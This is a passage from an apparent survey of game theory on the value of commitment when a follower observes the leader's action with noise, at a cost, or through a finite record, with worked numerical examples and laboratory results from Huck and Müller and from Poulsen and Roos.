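Randomising is also harder to justify when the leader can choose any quantity. He will randomise only if at least two quantities earn him the same highest payoff, which never happens if his expected profit has a single peak. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) reports that, under certain conditions, mixed equilibria do not exist in games with continuous choices where the follower has to pay to observe the leader. The leader would benefit if his action varied for some other reason.

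### Leaders with private reasons

Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, gives the leader private information that affects his own payoff but does not directly affect the follower's. Leaders with different information then choose different actions, so the follower cannot be sure of the action before the signal arrives, even if she knows exactly what each kind of leader would do.

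Suppose that in the two-quantity game, the leader privately learns one of three things before he chooses.

- There is a 5% chance that he is short of materials, which lowers his payoff from S by 2.
- There is a 2% chance that he has a bulk order, which raises his payoff from S by 2.
- Otherwise his payoffs are the usual ones.

A leader with a shortage plays C whatever the follower does. A leader with a bulk order plays S even if she ignores the signal. The chance of S is therefore between 2% and 95%, whatever the ordinary leader does. When the signal is wrong 1% of the time, the follower should match it if the chance of S is between 1% and 99%, so she always matches it. The ordinary leader then earns 4.77 from S and 3.23 from C, so he plays S. This is the only equilibrium, and neither player randomises in it.

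Both kinds of private information are necessary here. If there were shortages but no bulk orders, the game would have a second equilibrium in which the leader always played C. Every report of S would then be false, and the follower would ignore it. This is called *pooling*, where leaders with different information choose the same action, so a report about the action reveals nothing about them.

Maggi's general result has a similar exception. As Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report it, every equilibrium outcome must be close to the Stackelberg outcome if the noise is small, except that leaders within a certain range may pool.

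The signal also has to be accurate enough for the amount of private information. If its error rate in the example rose to 3%, a report of S would more likely be an error than a sign of a bulk order. The equilibrium in which the ordinary leader plays C would then return, and the one in which he plays S would remain.

The leader's private information must not directly affect the follower's payoff. Suppose the leader knows that demand is strong, and the follower would want to produce more if she knew it too. A large output by the leader might then encourage her to expand instead of making her cut back. Kim points out that the leader may or may not have an advantage in such cases.

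Maggi's argument suggests why a rival might pay attention to an unreliable report about a manager's contract. Owners have many reasons of their own for paying sales bonuses, such as the customer visits in the example of secret contracts. If bonuses differ between firms for reasons a rival cannot see, the rival can learn from a report that one manager gets a large bonus. A rival already certain of the terms would disregard the report.

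### What the signal is worth to the follower

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer offer a general explanation of why the leader's advantage vanishes in some of these models and survives in others. They imagine a leader who doesn't know whether the follower will receive a signal about the leader's action. They define the value of information as the difference between what informed and uninformed followers earn in the same equilibrium.

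Seeing the leader's choice has no value to a follower if the leader's payoffs are known and he does not randomise, because the follower already knows what he will do. In one example, the leader plays his Cournot quantity a third of the time, and a follower who sees his choice earns 3.33 on average, compared with 2.67 for one who does not.

One argument is that when the follower is free to ignore a noisy signal, the leader's commitment has value only if the signal is useful to the follower. On this view, the signal will nearly always be useful because nobody is completely certain of another person's rationality, preferences or beliefs, which seems right.

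But the two-quantity game shows that their condition is slightly too strict. In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium at a 1% error rate, the follower earns 2.41, and she would earn the same if she ignored the signal and always played S. The leader keeps nearly all of his advantage even though the signal is worth nothing to her, because she only has to be willing to respond to it, not to gain by responding.

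In the example with shortages and bulk orders, by contrast, the follower gains 0.064 per game by matching the signal. This gives her a positive reason to attend to it, so private information is a more reliable basis for commitment than randomising.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also claim that even the slightest uncertainty about the leader makes information valuable. That is true of a perfect signal, but an imperfect one is valuable only if the follower's uncertainty is greater than the signal's error rate. For example, a follower who is 99.5% sure of S still does best to ignore a signal that is wrong 1% of the time.

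### An incumbent who may or may not be committed

Adolph and Wolfstetter describe a case in which private information does not restore the commitment. A chain store faces a different potential entrant in each of a series of markets. Each entrant does best to enter if the store will give way, and fighting is expensive for the store. Selten showed in 1978 that if the number of markets is finite, the store should give way in the last market, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the first. He called this a paradox because one would expect a store to fight early on to deter later entrants.

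Kreps and Wilson resolved the paradox in 1982 by assuming a small chance that the store likes to fight. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that such a taste could come from an earlier commitment. Adolph and Wolfstetter give the example of managers whose contracts reward them for fighting, and ask whether a rational store would choose that commitment if entrants could misread it.

In Adolph and Wolfstetter's model, there is a small chance that the store can bind itself to a complete plan for all its markets. Otherwise it can announce a plan but need not follow it. Entrants don't know which kind of store they face, and the signal they receive about its plan is almost always right. Under these assumptions, every entrant enters and the store never fights.

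Suppose an entrant gains 0.50 if the store gives way and loses 0.50 if it fights. He then stays out only if he thinks the chance of a fight is at least 50%. The store has a 10% chance of being committed. Consider the last market in which a committed store plans to fight.

An uncommitted store has announced the same plan and copied it until then, so the entrant still puts the chance of commitment at 10%. He knows that an uncommitted store will give way now, since a fight could not keep anyone out later, so he expects a fight only 10% of the time and enters. The committed store would have done better to leave this fight out of its plan. Entrants would not have reacted to the change, because they treat any signal of an unexpected plan as an error. The same reasoning then applies to the last fight remaining in the plan.

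This result does not contradict Maggi's, because private information plays a different role in the two models. Maggi's leaders choose different actions because their payoffs differ, so a signal about the action is informative. Here, the committed and uncommitted stores have the same payoffs. The committed store follows a plan that entrants can work out in advance, and the uncommitted store announces the same plan because it loses nothing by doing so. The two types therefore pool, and entrants learn nothing from the signal.

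Adolph and Wolfstetter also do not let the store commit to a random plan, though they acknowledge that random plans might preserve the value of commitment, as they do in Bagwell's example. If a few stores fought entrants for reasons of their own, as Kreps and Wilson assumed, an uncommitted store could again imitate them, and most entrants would stay out.

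## Theory: followers who must pay to look or infer from past play

In the models with noisy signals, the follower gets information, though sometimes wrong, without spending time or money on it, but outside those models she often has to spend one or the other.

*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) studies followers who can pay to see the leader's action exactly and who otherwise learn nothing. If neither player randomises, any cost of looking, however small, removes the leader's advantage. In the two-quantity game, a follower who is certain the leader will play S won't pay to check, so the leader can play C unseen. In the only equilibrium without randomising, therefore, the follower never looks and both play C.

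### A leader who is checked half the time

Várdy also found that if the cost of looking is low enough, a mixed equilibrium preserves the leader's whole advantage. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the payoffs of the two-quantity game.

Let k be the cost of looking and x the probability that the leader plays S. If x is above one half, a follower who doesn't look does best to play S. If the leader has played C, she gets 1.60 less than she would have by looking, before paying k. Looking therefore gains her 1.60 × (1 − x) on average, and she is indifferent between looking and not looking when x = 1 − k/1.60. This value of x is above one half only if k is below 0.80.

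The leader earns 4.80 from S whether or not the follower looks, because she plays S either way. From C he earns 3.20 if she looks and 6.40 if she doesn't, so he is indifferent between S and C if she looks half the time.

| Cost of looking | Chance that the leader plays S | Chance that the follower looks | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff, less the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 99% | 50% | 4.80 | 2.41 |
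| 0.16 | 90% | 50% | 4.80 | 2.48 |
| 0.40 | 75% | 50% | 4.80 | 2.60 |
| Just under 0.80 | Just over 50% | 50% | 4.80 | 2.80 |
| Above 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 4.80 |

In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader's payoff falls as errors become more common. When the follower must pay to look, the leader's payoff stays at 4.80 until the cost of looking reaches 0.80, then drops to 3.20. The follower gains as looking becomes more expensive, because the leader has to play C more often to keep her willing to pay, and she earns more when he plays C.

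The game also has a second mixed equilibrium, in which he plays S with a probability of only k/1.6 and she plays C whenever she doesn't look. He then earns 3.20, so the players again face the problem of which equilibrium to expect. (Morgan and Várdy have put that question to laboratory subjects.)

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer suggest that private information can settle this. In the earlier example with shortages and bulk orders, the chance of S was between 2% and 95% whatever the ordinary leader did, so looking is worth at least 0.032 to the follower. If looking costs less than that, she always looks, and the ordinary leader always plays S.

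Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also distinguish followers who choose whether to look from followers who can't avoid seeing. The leader's advantage depends on the information being useful to the follower in the first case but not in the second. A leader would therefore rather show the follower the evidence directly than leave it in a public archive. The follower would prefer the opposite, because she earns more when the leader knows that she can't see his move.

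### Why a firm cannot keep its rival looking

Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, find that mixed strategies do not preserve the value of commitment in many standard games. If the follower has to pay a small cost to observe the leader, both earn what they would if she could not observe him. Their examples include leader-follower competition in quantities and in prices. These games differ from the two-quantity game because a firm can choose outputs between the two it might randomise over.

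In the market example, let firm 1 choose its output first and let firm 2 pay 0.005 to see it. Firm 1 could try to keep firm 2 looking by tossing a coin between 5.8 and 6.2 units. Firm 2 would earn an average of 9.01 before the fee if it saw the output and 9 if it didn't, so it would pay. Firm 1 would earn 17.98 from either output, but while firm 2 is looking, firm 1 can earn 18 by making 6 units. It therefore makes 6 every time, and firm 2 realises this and stops paying. Firm 1 would then earn more by making 4.5.

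However often firm 2 looks, firm 1's expected profit has a single peak, so firm 1 has one best output. Firm 2 can work out that output without paying to look. In equilibrium, it therefore never looks, and each firm makes the Cournot output of 4.

When firm 2 had a 50% chance of reading the contract of firm 1's manager, the owner kept about two thirds of the gain from a public contract. That calculation assumed that firm 2 would see a leaked contract whether or not it wanted to. If firm 2 has to pay to read the contract, it won't, because it already knows what output to expect. The owner will then drop the bonus, so a published bonus that firm 2 must pay to read commits her no better than a secret one.

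Contracts that back up threats are less vulnerable because they can work even when nobody reads them, as the tough contract can in the ultimatum game.

In quantity competition the follower gains when the leader's commitment collapses, earning 16 instead of 9. In price competition both firms lose. A leader who knows that his rival is watching charges more, which lets her charge more too. She would gladly promise to look, but once he has set his price she has no reason to pay to see it.

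Morgan and Várdy also report that the leader's advantage returns if the players are not fully rational. They use *quantal-response equilibrium*, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. The advantage seems to return for two reasons. The leader's output now varies a little, which gives the follower something to learn by looking. The follower may also look when doing so costs slightly more than it earns her, because the mistake loses her so little. If firm 2 looked half the time for that second reason alone, firm 1 would make 4.8 units and earn 17.28.

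The second effect makes the theorem hard to apply to actual firms. The theorem requires firm 2 to refuse to spend 0.005 when its profit is about 9, and the argument would fail for a company that reads its rivals' filings out of habit.

### Seeing the effort or seeing the result

Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, apply the same reasoning to rivals who spend effort or money to win a prize. They distinguish a *contest*, where the second mover can pay to see how much effort the first made, from a *tournament*, where she can pay to see what that effort achieved.

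Lobbying is their example of a contest. One group can find out that another has hired an expensive firm, but nobody knows how effective the firm has been until the legislature votes. Suppose a favourable law is worth 12 to one group, the favourite, and blocking it is worth 8 to the other, the underdog. Each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending.

| | Favourite spends | Underdog spends | Favourite's expected gain | Underdog's expected gain |
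|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's spending | 2.88 | 1.92 | 4.32 | 1.28 |
| Favourite spends first, and underdog sees it | 4.50 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| Underdog spends first, and favourite sees it | 2.67 | 1.33 | 5.33 | 1.33 |

Each group does better by moving first than by moving simultaneously, as long as the other group sees its spending for free. Both groups gain if the underdog moves first, because the favourite responds to a small outlay with a smaller one of its own. Earlier models therefore predicted that underdogs would choose to lead and favourites would choose to wait.

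Morgan and Várdy prove that any cost of looking restores the outcome in the first row. This holds whether the order of moves is fixed or the groups choose their own timing and each knows whether the other has already acted. In the example, the favourite would gain about 1 from the outcome in the third row, but when it has to decide whether to look, it won't spend even 0.01. Morgan and Várdy take this as a new justification for treating lobbying as a simultaneous game.

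In a tournament, by contrast, the leader keeps the full value of moving first if the cost of looking is low enough. The paper's example is the long jump. The second jumper may know exactly how hard the first tried, but luck also affects the distance, so she still benefits from finding out how far he jumped. Because she looks, he can influence her effort by trying harder.

The same is true of firms. If firm 1's output were 0.2 units above or below its target, with equal probability, firm 2 would pay up to 0.01 to see the output. Firm 1 would then aim for 6 units and earn 17.98. This randomness protects the commitment because it affects what the leader does, whereas the randomness in Bagwell's model affects only what the follower observes and destroys the commitment.

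Pelosse argues in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* that the leader in a contest can recover his advantage if the follower chooses how precisely to observe his effort. She pays for a probability τ of seeing his true effort. Otherwise she sees an effort drawn at random from those he might have made, and she can't tell which she has seen. A higher τ costs more, and τ = 1 is too expensive to buy.

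If the leader always makes the same effort, the follower does not pay for a more precise signal of it, and the outcome is the same as if they moved simultaneously. But Pelosse claims that a leader who is the favourite can randomise between two nearby efforts and earn more than if the follower could observe her effort for free.

There are reasons to doubt this. Pelosse suggests that the leader could hand the lottery to a trustworthy third party, but the follower doesn't see what the third party has been told. Like a principal with a secret contract, the leader is then tempted to rig the lottery in favour of whichever effort gives him the highest payoff, just as firm 1 would choose 6 units instead of tossing its coin.

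One step in the proof also looks weak. Pelosse makes the higher effort so rare that its extra cost becomes negligible. But the leader's gain comes from the follower's reaction to the possibility of that effort, and this reaction becomes negligible too.

### A lottery that the follower knows only from a record

Some leaders want to commit to a lottery rather than a single action. If the leader in the two-quantity game could publicly bind himself to play S with probability x, the follower would play S whenever x was at least one half, assuming that she chooses the reply he prefers at exactly one half, where she is indifferent. His payoff would then be 6.40 − 1.60x, so he would choose one half and earn 5.60, compared with 4.80 from committing to S alone.

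A follower cannot observe the probabilities with which the leader chooses actions, so she can only estimate them from the leader's past actions. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a follower who sees N past actions, each drawn from the same probability distribution, and plays her best reply to the proportions she observes.

If the leader uses the 50% lottery and N is odd, half of all possible records contain more C than S. After those records, the follower plays C and the leader earns 2.40. After the other half, he earns 5.60. His average is 4.00, which is less than he would get by always playing S. A longer record does not help. It brings the follower's estimate closer to 50%, but she is still as likely to estimate just below 50% as just above it.

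In Muthukumar and Sahai's example, the leader loses all or nearly all of his advantage. He would earn ½ if the follower knew his lottery. When the follower sees only a finite record of N observations, the leader earns ½ and −½ about equally often, for an average of exactly zero if N is odd. If N is even, the average is slightly above zero because a tied record favours the leader, but this benefit fades as N grows.

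They prove that in games where the leader has two actions, some of this loss remains however long the record is, provided that the leader's best commitment is a lottery and his payoff jumps when the follower changes her reply. A leader whose best commitment is a single action does not suffer this loss, because every record shows only that action.

The leader can remedy this by moving the lottery away from the point where the follower switches her choice, which gives up a little of the ideal payoff. The table shows the result for the two-quantity game.

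| Past actions on record | Payoff from playing S half the time | Best chance of playing S | Payoff from that lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 100% | 4.80 |
| 11 | 4.00 | 77% | 5.09 |
| 101 | 4.00 | 62% | 5.39 |
| 1,001 | 4.00 | 54% | 5.52 |
| Unlimited | 5.60 | 50% | 5.60 |

With 101 observations, the leader plays S 62% of the time, and fewer than 1% of records mislead the follower. Muthukumar and Sahai show that such adjusted lotteries also approach the ideal payoff in games with many actions, if the record is long enough relative to the number of actions. The required safety margin shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√N. Finding the best lottery is computationally hard in general, but the adjusted one can be calculated quickly from the ideal one.

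A short record can also lead the follower to make a mistake that benefits the leader. In another of their examples, the ideal lottery can earn more than its ideal payoff when the follower has seen very few actions, but it earns less once the follower has seen eight or more. They prove that any gain above the ideal payoff shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of actions observed, so a leader has little to gain in the long run from misleading followers.

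Muthukumar and Sahai's analysis depends heavily on the assumption that the follower knows nothing about the leader's payoffs and therefore relies on the record. A follower who knew his payoffs could work out that he would play S 62% of the time. She would then play S without consulting the record and dismiss the occasional run of C as chance, which would give him an incentive to play C, as in Bagwell's problem. The assumption seems reasonable for a stranger watching a guard, but much less so for two firms that have competed for years. The analysis also requires that the leader be unable to abandon the lottery when the game that matters is played.

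### Patrols and the people who watch them

Security planners use this kind of model to schedule guards. A defender has too few guards to protect every target, so he randomises which ones to cover, and an attacker watches before choosing where to strike.

In a simple example, a defender has one guard for two airport terminals. A successful attack on terminal A is worth 2 to the attacker and costs the defender 10. At terminal B, both figures are 1. An attack on a guarded terminal achieves nothing. If the attacker knew how likely the guard was to be at each terminal, the defender would do best to guard A two thirds of the time. That is just enough to send the attacker to B, and the defender's expected loss is 0.67.

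If the attacker watches for ten days and trusts what he sees, the same lottery gives him a 44% chance of seeing the guard at A on six days or fewer, in which case he attacks A. The expected loss rises to 1.84. Guarding A 85% of the time cuts the chance that he attacks A to 5% and the expected loss to 0.88, even though it leaves B exposed more often.

Muthukumar and Sahai ran simulations with five targets and randomly chosen payoffs. The ideal lottery did badly on average, and their adjusted lotteries did much better even when the attacker had seen a great many patrols.

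An earlier model of limited surveillance allows for attackers who either see the lottery perfectly or don't see it at all. Other work found that in some security games the defender's strategy is the same in both cases, so he doesn't need to know whether anyone is watching. This is true of the terminals, since the guard is at A two thirds of the time in the simultaneous equilibrium too. But the result covers only perfect observation and no observation, not an attacker who has watched for ten days.

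Pita and colleagues (2010) assumed that attackers lean towards the guess that every target is equally well guarded. If an attacker gave this guess 30% weight, the defender would have to guard A about 74% of the time to make him believe it was guarded the necessary two thirds of the time. Muthukumar and Sahai point out that this makes the attacker's error predictable, whereas an error from a short record is random. Two papers from 2012 instead modelled attackers who update their beliefs from a limited number of observations. In simulations, defenders could sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg payoff.

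An attacker's poor surveillance can't hurt the defender if the game is *zero-sum*, meaning that the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. The defender chooses his lottery assuming that the attacker will make the most damaging reply, so the attacker's mistakes can only help him. In a zero-sum example from Muthukumar and Sahai, the leader earns ¾ on average against a follower who has seen one action, compared with ½ against one who knows the lottery.

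An attacker may also know the lottery and get an unreliable look at today's patrol. A leader in such a game wants people to know his odds but not his move. Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024), in *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, find that the result lies between what happens when the follower sees nothing of the leader's action and what happens when she sees it perfectly. In one of their examples, the leader loses about 0.22 per game in the first case and 2 in the second.

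### Reputations built on imperfect records

A leader who faces many followers in turn may not need a binding commitment if he can persuade them by his past behaviour. Suppose each follower plays the two-quantity game once, knows what the leader did in every earlier game, and starts out believing there is a 1% chance that he is someone who always plays S.

A follower plays C only if she thinks S is less likely than C. Each time the leader surprises such a follower by playing S, the suspicion at least doubles. After six surprises it is at least 64%, and later followers play S. The leader earns 3.20 less than the Stackelberg payoff in each surprise, so he loses at most 19.20 in total, and his average over 1,000 games falls by less than 0.02.

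*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) extends this logic to followers who see the leader's strategy only imperfectly. If different strategies produce statistically different records, a very patient leader earns close to his Stackelberg payoff in every Nash equilibrium, except in games with special payoffs. This result requires followers to believe from the start that some leaders will stick to the strategy whatever happens. In Adolph and Wolfstetter's model, by contrast, committed stores choose their own plans, and entrants treat any sign of an unexpected plan as an error.

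Levine and Martinelli (1998), in *Reputation with noisy precommitment*, consider a leader who must choose one action for the whole series of games. He knows how long the series will last, but the followers don't. They get a noisy signal of his action, and the noise vanishes over time. Even in a long series, the leader can fail to earn his Stackelberg payoff, because followers who are certain that he has chosen S ignore the signal, as in Bagwell's model. Levine and Martinelli show that a chance of the leader choosing the wrong action by mistake solves this problem, provided that the signal is informative enough.

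This remedy is more powerful with a growing record than in a single game, where slips had to be more common than false signals. Suppose that the leader slips once in 1,000 times, that each report is wrong 1% of the time, and that followers see all past reports. A single report of C is about ten times as likely to be false as to reveal a slip. But two independent reports of C are about ten times as likely to reveal a slip as to be both false, so the follower believes them and plays C. A leader who chose C would fool only the first follower or two, so he does better with S unless the series is very short.

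A record may also show what a leader did without showing why. Schelling's insurance company can build a reputation for going to court, but motorists may know only how often it sues, not how strong its evidence was each time. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) studies leaders who act on signals that nobody else ever sees. Such a leader can become known for how often she takes each action, but not necessarily for the rule that links her actions to her signals.

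They find that she can still secure her Stackelberg payoff if different kinds of committed leader leave distinguishable records and her ideal strategy is what they call *confound-defeating*. Roughly, this means that she would not prefer another rule that leaves the same record.

An insurer that wants people to believe it sues in the strongest fifth of its cases can probably meet the second condition, since those are the cases it would choose if it were going to sue in a fifth of them. It could not build a reputation for suing in the weakest fifth, because it could switch to the strongest fifth without changing the record.

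## Laboratory experiments

At an error rate of 1%, the two-quantity game has one equilibrium in which the leader keeps nearly all of his commitment value and two in which he keeps almost none. The theory does not determine which equilibrium people will reach, because that depends on what they expect of each other. Several economists have therefore paid students to play such games.

### Signals written on an envelope

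Huck and Müller ran the two-quantity game at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. They divided 120 economics undergraduates into three groups of 40, each with 20 leaders and 20 followers. The follower's signal was always right in the first group, wrong 1% of the time in the second and wrong 10% of the time in the third. Each group played five rounds. Players kept the same role throughout, never met the same opponent twice and earned about 25 German marks on average. The instructions called them A and B and their actions "left" and "right", without any reference to firms or markets. Another 22 people later played ten rounds with a 10% error rate.

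In the groups with errors, the leader wrote his choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn. In the 1% group, the experimenters wrote the wrong action on the outside of the envelope if he drew number 100, and the right one otherwise. The follower wrote her reply on the sealed envelope, then opened it to see what he had done. Followers could therefore learn how reliable the signals were, which a firm watching a rival often cannot do.

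| | No errors | 1% errors | 10% errors | 10% errors, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders choosing S in the first round** | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 3 of 11 |
| **Leaders choosing S in the last round** | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 9 of 11 |
| **Share of S in all leaders' choices** | 77% | 83% | 51% | 71% |
| **Leader's average payoff** | 4.21 | 4.37 | 4.18 | 4.16 |

The payoffs in the last row follow from the outcomes Huck and Müller report. If everyone had played the equilibrium that Bagwell emphasised, every leader would have earned 3.20. Instead, leaders in all four groups kept between 60% and 73% of the commitment value of 1.60, and they earned the most when the error rate was 1%.

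Errors in the signal discouraged leaders from choosing S at first. With a 10% error rate, only 7 of 20 chose S in the first round, compared with 15 of 20 when the signal was perfect. Huck and Müller accept that Bagwell's result may have some bearing on inexperienced players who can clearly see that the signal is unreliable. But in the five-round group with 10% errors, leaders earned an average of 4.55 when they chose S and 3.79 when they chose C, so those choosing C had good reason to switch.

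In the ten-round group, eight of the eleven leaders began with C. All eight switched to S in the second round, even though four of them had just earned 6.40, the highest payoff in the game. Several leaders then went back to C. From the eighth round on, nine leaders always chose S and the other two always chose C.

Leaders chose S 77% of the time with a perfect signal and 83% of the time with 1% errors, a difference that no theory of commitment predicts. Huck and Müller, who watched the session, think the leaders with a perfect signal understood the game after two rounds and got bored. A bad experience with S could explain only 3 of these leaders' 23 choices of C. Some may also have wanted to even out what they and the followers earned. Either way, the difference is not evidence that errors help a leader.

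These results do not contradict Bagwell's theorem, which is a proof about equilibria without randomising. They contradict the claim that such an equilibrium describes what experienced players do. In that equilibrium, the follower answers every signal with C. Huck and Müller count 212 cases in which a follower saw a signal of S, and she answered with C in only 16 of them. (The round-by-round figures in their tables add up to 208 cases, which makes no real difference.)

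Followers trusted the signal from the start. Of the 26 who saw a signal of S in the first round, 23 replied with S. In the learning models that Oechssler and Schlag studied, a population that starts close to the Cournot outcome can get stuck there. None of the student groups started close to it, even where most leaders began with C, because followers were ready to respond to S as soon as leaders tried it.

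### Trust or calculation

Huck and Müller's explanation is that followers simply took the signal for the action, but the experiment cannot separate these followers from ones who worked out that they should trust the signal, because both would have behaved in almost the same way. The signal was right in 294 of the 310 games where errors were possible. With a 1% error rate, a follower does best to match the signal as long as between 1% and 99% of leaders choose S. With a 10% error rate, the range is 10% to 90%. The share of leaders choosing S stayed within the range in every round but one, when 10 of 11 chose S with a 10% error rate.

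A sharper test would have followers make a different choice if they trusted the signal than if they calculated their best response. The experimenter could tell followers that the leader is a computer that always plays S, and then show some of them a signal of C. A follower who answered with C would be trusting the signal over what she already knew about the leader.

The two leaders who kept choosing C in the ten-round group told Huck and Müller that they found it less risky, particularly because it avoided the lowest payoff, 1.60. Their caution kept signals of C believable. In the last round, 2 of 11 leaders played C and the signal was wrong 10% of the time, so a signal of C was about twice as likely to be true as false. The other nine leaders could therefore play S every time and still rely on followers to heed the signal. Maggi's leaders protected the commitment in the same way, because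 their different private reasons led them to choose different actions.

This makes it hard to assess Huck and Müller's tentative suggestion that the students reached van Damme and Hurkens's noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. In that equilibrium, leaders play S 99% of the time when the error rate is 1% and 90% of the time when it is 10%. The last-round figures of 19 out of 20 and 9 out of 11 are compatible with this. But 9 out of 11 is also compatible with leaders playing S 60% of the time, so the test has little power.

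There is even less evidence on followers. In equilibrium, they ignore a signal of C 49% of the time when the error rate is 1% and 37.5% of the time when it is 10%. Only one follower saw a signal of C in the last round of the 1% group, and four did in the last round of the ten-round group. One of these five answered with S, and Huck and Müller could not reject the equilibrium on so few observations.

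Including earlier rounds gives more observations, but the players may still have been learning then. In the last five rounds of the ten-round group, followers saw a signal of C 15 times and answered with S only once, whereas in equilibrium there would be between five and six such replies. This looks more like trust in the signal than randomising, though the evidence is limited because the same few people made all 15 choices. The payoffs also fit the equilibrium poorly. In equilibrium S and C earn the leader the same amount, but S earned more in both five-round groups with errors.

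Huck and Müller could have collected more data by asking every follower in advance how she would respond to each signal. They decided against this because they and Güth had recently found in another experiment that people may answer such questions differently from how they play.

All these figures come from the 1998 working paper. The paper published in 2000 describes four versions of the game instead of three, each with a different signal quality. Huck and Müller repeat in its abstract that experienced players do not behave as Bagwell's result predicts, but they no longer claim support there for the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. That seems right, because the finding that followers respond to the signal is strong but the finding about exact proportions is weak, partly because each five-round treatment in the working paper was a single group whose members learned from one another, so its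 100 choices are not independent observations.

### Followers who punish the leader

Experiments with only two quantities to choose from may overstate how robust commitment is. Huck and Müller thought that with more choices, play might settle between the Stackelberg and Cournot outcomes.

In *Noisy leadership*, Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002) ran duopoly experiments in which the follower saw the leader's quantity either exactly or not at all, and they varied the probability that she saw it. In theory, this kind of imperfection harms the leader only mildly, as with a contract that may leak. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their quantities, but they did not fully exploit their position. Güth, Müller and Spiegel (2006) likewise conclude in the published version that the leader's advantage was smaller than the theory predicts.

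The shortfall arose partly because informed followers produced slightly more than their best reply. Müller and colleagues suggest that followers regarded the Cournot outcome as fair and punished leaders who tried to do better.

In the market example, such a punishment can cost firm 2 very little. If firm 1 makes 6 units, firm 2's best reply is 3, which earns it 9. If firm 2 makes 3.5 instead, it gives up only 0.25, but firm 1's profit falls from 18 to 15, below the 16 it would earn in the Cournot outcome. Suppose firm 2 always adds a quarter of a unit to its best reply for each unit that firm 1 makes above 4. Firm 1 then does best by making about 4.67 units, which earns it 16.33, so it keeps only a sixth of its advantage even though firm 2 sees everything.

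In the two-quantity game, by contrast, a follower can punish the leader for playing S only by playing C, which lowers her own payoff from 2.40 to 0.80. That may be why followers in Huck and Müller's experiment rarely did it. With a perfect signal, they answered S with C in about 10% of cases, and one person gave half of those replies.

Müller and colleagues also found that uninformed followers tried to predict the leader's quantity and then chose the best reply to their prediction. People without a signal evidently do think about what the leader is likely to do, which bears on whether Huck and Müller's followers could do nothing but trust their signal. When people have a signal, they may rely on it because it saves them the effort of predicting and is usually right.

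### Followers who must pay to look

Experiments with a free signal cannot show whether followers would pay for one. In *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, Morgan and Várdy (2004) studied games in which the follower must pay to see the leader's action. Surprisingly, the mixed equilibrium that favours the leader implies that, up to a limit, the follower looks just as often when looking costs more.

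The equilibrium in which the follower never looks requires her to be certain of what the leader will do. Huck and Müller's leaders never behaved uniformly enough for that, so a follower should pay a small fee to look. If she had no signal, seeing the leader's choice would have gained her an average of 0.08 against the leaders of the 1% group in its last round, 0.29 against those of the ten-round group in its last round, and 0.37 against those of the group with a perfect signal over all rounds.

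Leaders might behave differently if they knew that looking was expensive. But the variety in their choices is one reason to expect that a small cost of looking would not destroy the commitment. It also fits Morgan and Várdy's theoretical finding in *The Fragility of Commitment*, which assumes that players sometimes choose a slightly worse option.

### Followers who choose not to look

A follower may also do better by refusing free information, as she would in the two-quantity game if the leader knew she had refused it. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) tested whether 254 subjects at the University of Copenhagen understood this.

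In the game, two players divide 100 points. Player A demands a number of points, and then player B does. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both get what they demanded, and otherwise both get nothing. If B sees that A has demanded 99, her best reply is to demand the remaining point, so A should demand at least 99. But if A knows that B will not look at A's demand, the two are in effect choosing at the same time, and an equal split is the obvious solution.

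Before A made his demand, B decided whether she would see it. In one treatment, A learned of her decision before making his demand. In another treatment he did not, and B should then always choose to see the demand, because A cannot respond to her decision and seeing his demand lets her fit her own to it. The subjects played 15 rounds in fixed roles, with random opponents.

| | A's average demand | A's average earnings | B's average earnings |
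|---|---|---|---|
| **A knows that B will look** | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| **A knows that B will not look** | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| **A does not know, and B looks** | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| **A does not know, and B does not look** | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |

Not looking raised B's earnings by about 15 points if A knew about it and lowered them by about 12 if A did not. In the second case, A demanded about 60 on average and B about 49, so their demands often totaled more than 100. This is direct evidence for Schelling's point that a commitment works only if the other side learns of it.

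B players did not immediately see the advantage of avoiding the information. When A could see whether B had looked, fewer than 40% of B players avoided it at first, but more than 85% did by the end, with an average of 70.7%. When A could not see this, an average of 18.2% avoided it, and most B players looked from the first round. They understood immediately that information helps them choose, but needed several rounds to learn that having it changes what their opponent does.

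Poulsen and Roos find that a B player was more likely to avoid the information if doing so had earned her more in the past. They also find a general rise in avoidance over time in most versions of their analysis and interpret it as a growing understanding of the game. Much of the learning could still come from repeating choices that had earned more, which someone who hires a delegate only once cannot do.

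The incentive to learn was also weaker than in theory. A players who knew that B would look demanded 63 on average, not the predicted 99, because high demands were risky. In a treatment where B always saw the demand, about 22% of B players who faced a demand of 65 asked for more than the remaining 35, which left both with nothing. At a demand of 80, about 70% did so. Player A therefore earned about 46 whether B looked or not. B's gain from not looking came almost entirely from reaching agreements that would otherwise have failed, and hardly at all at A's expense.

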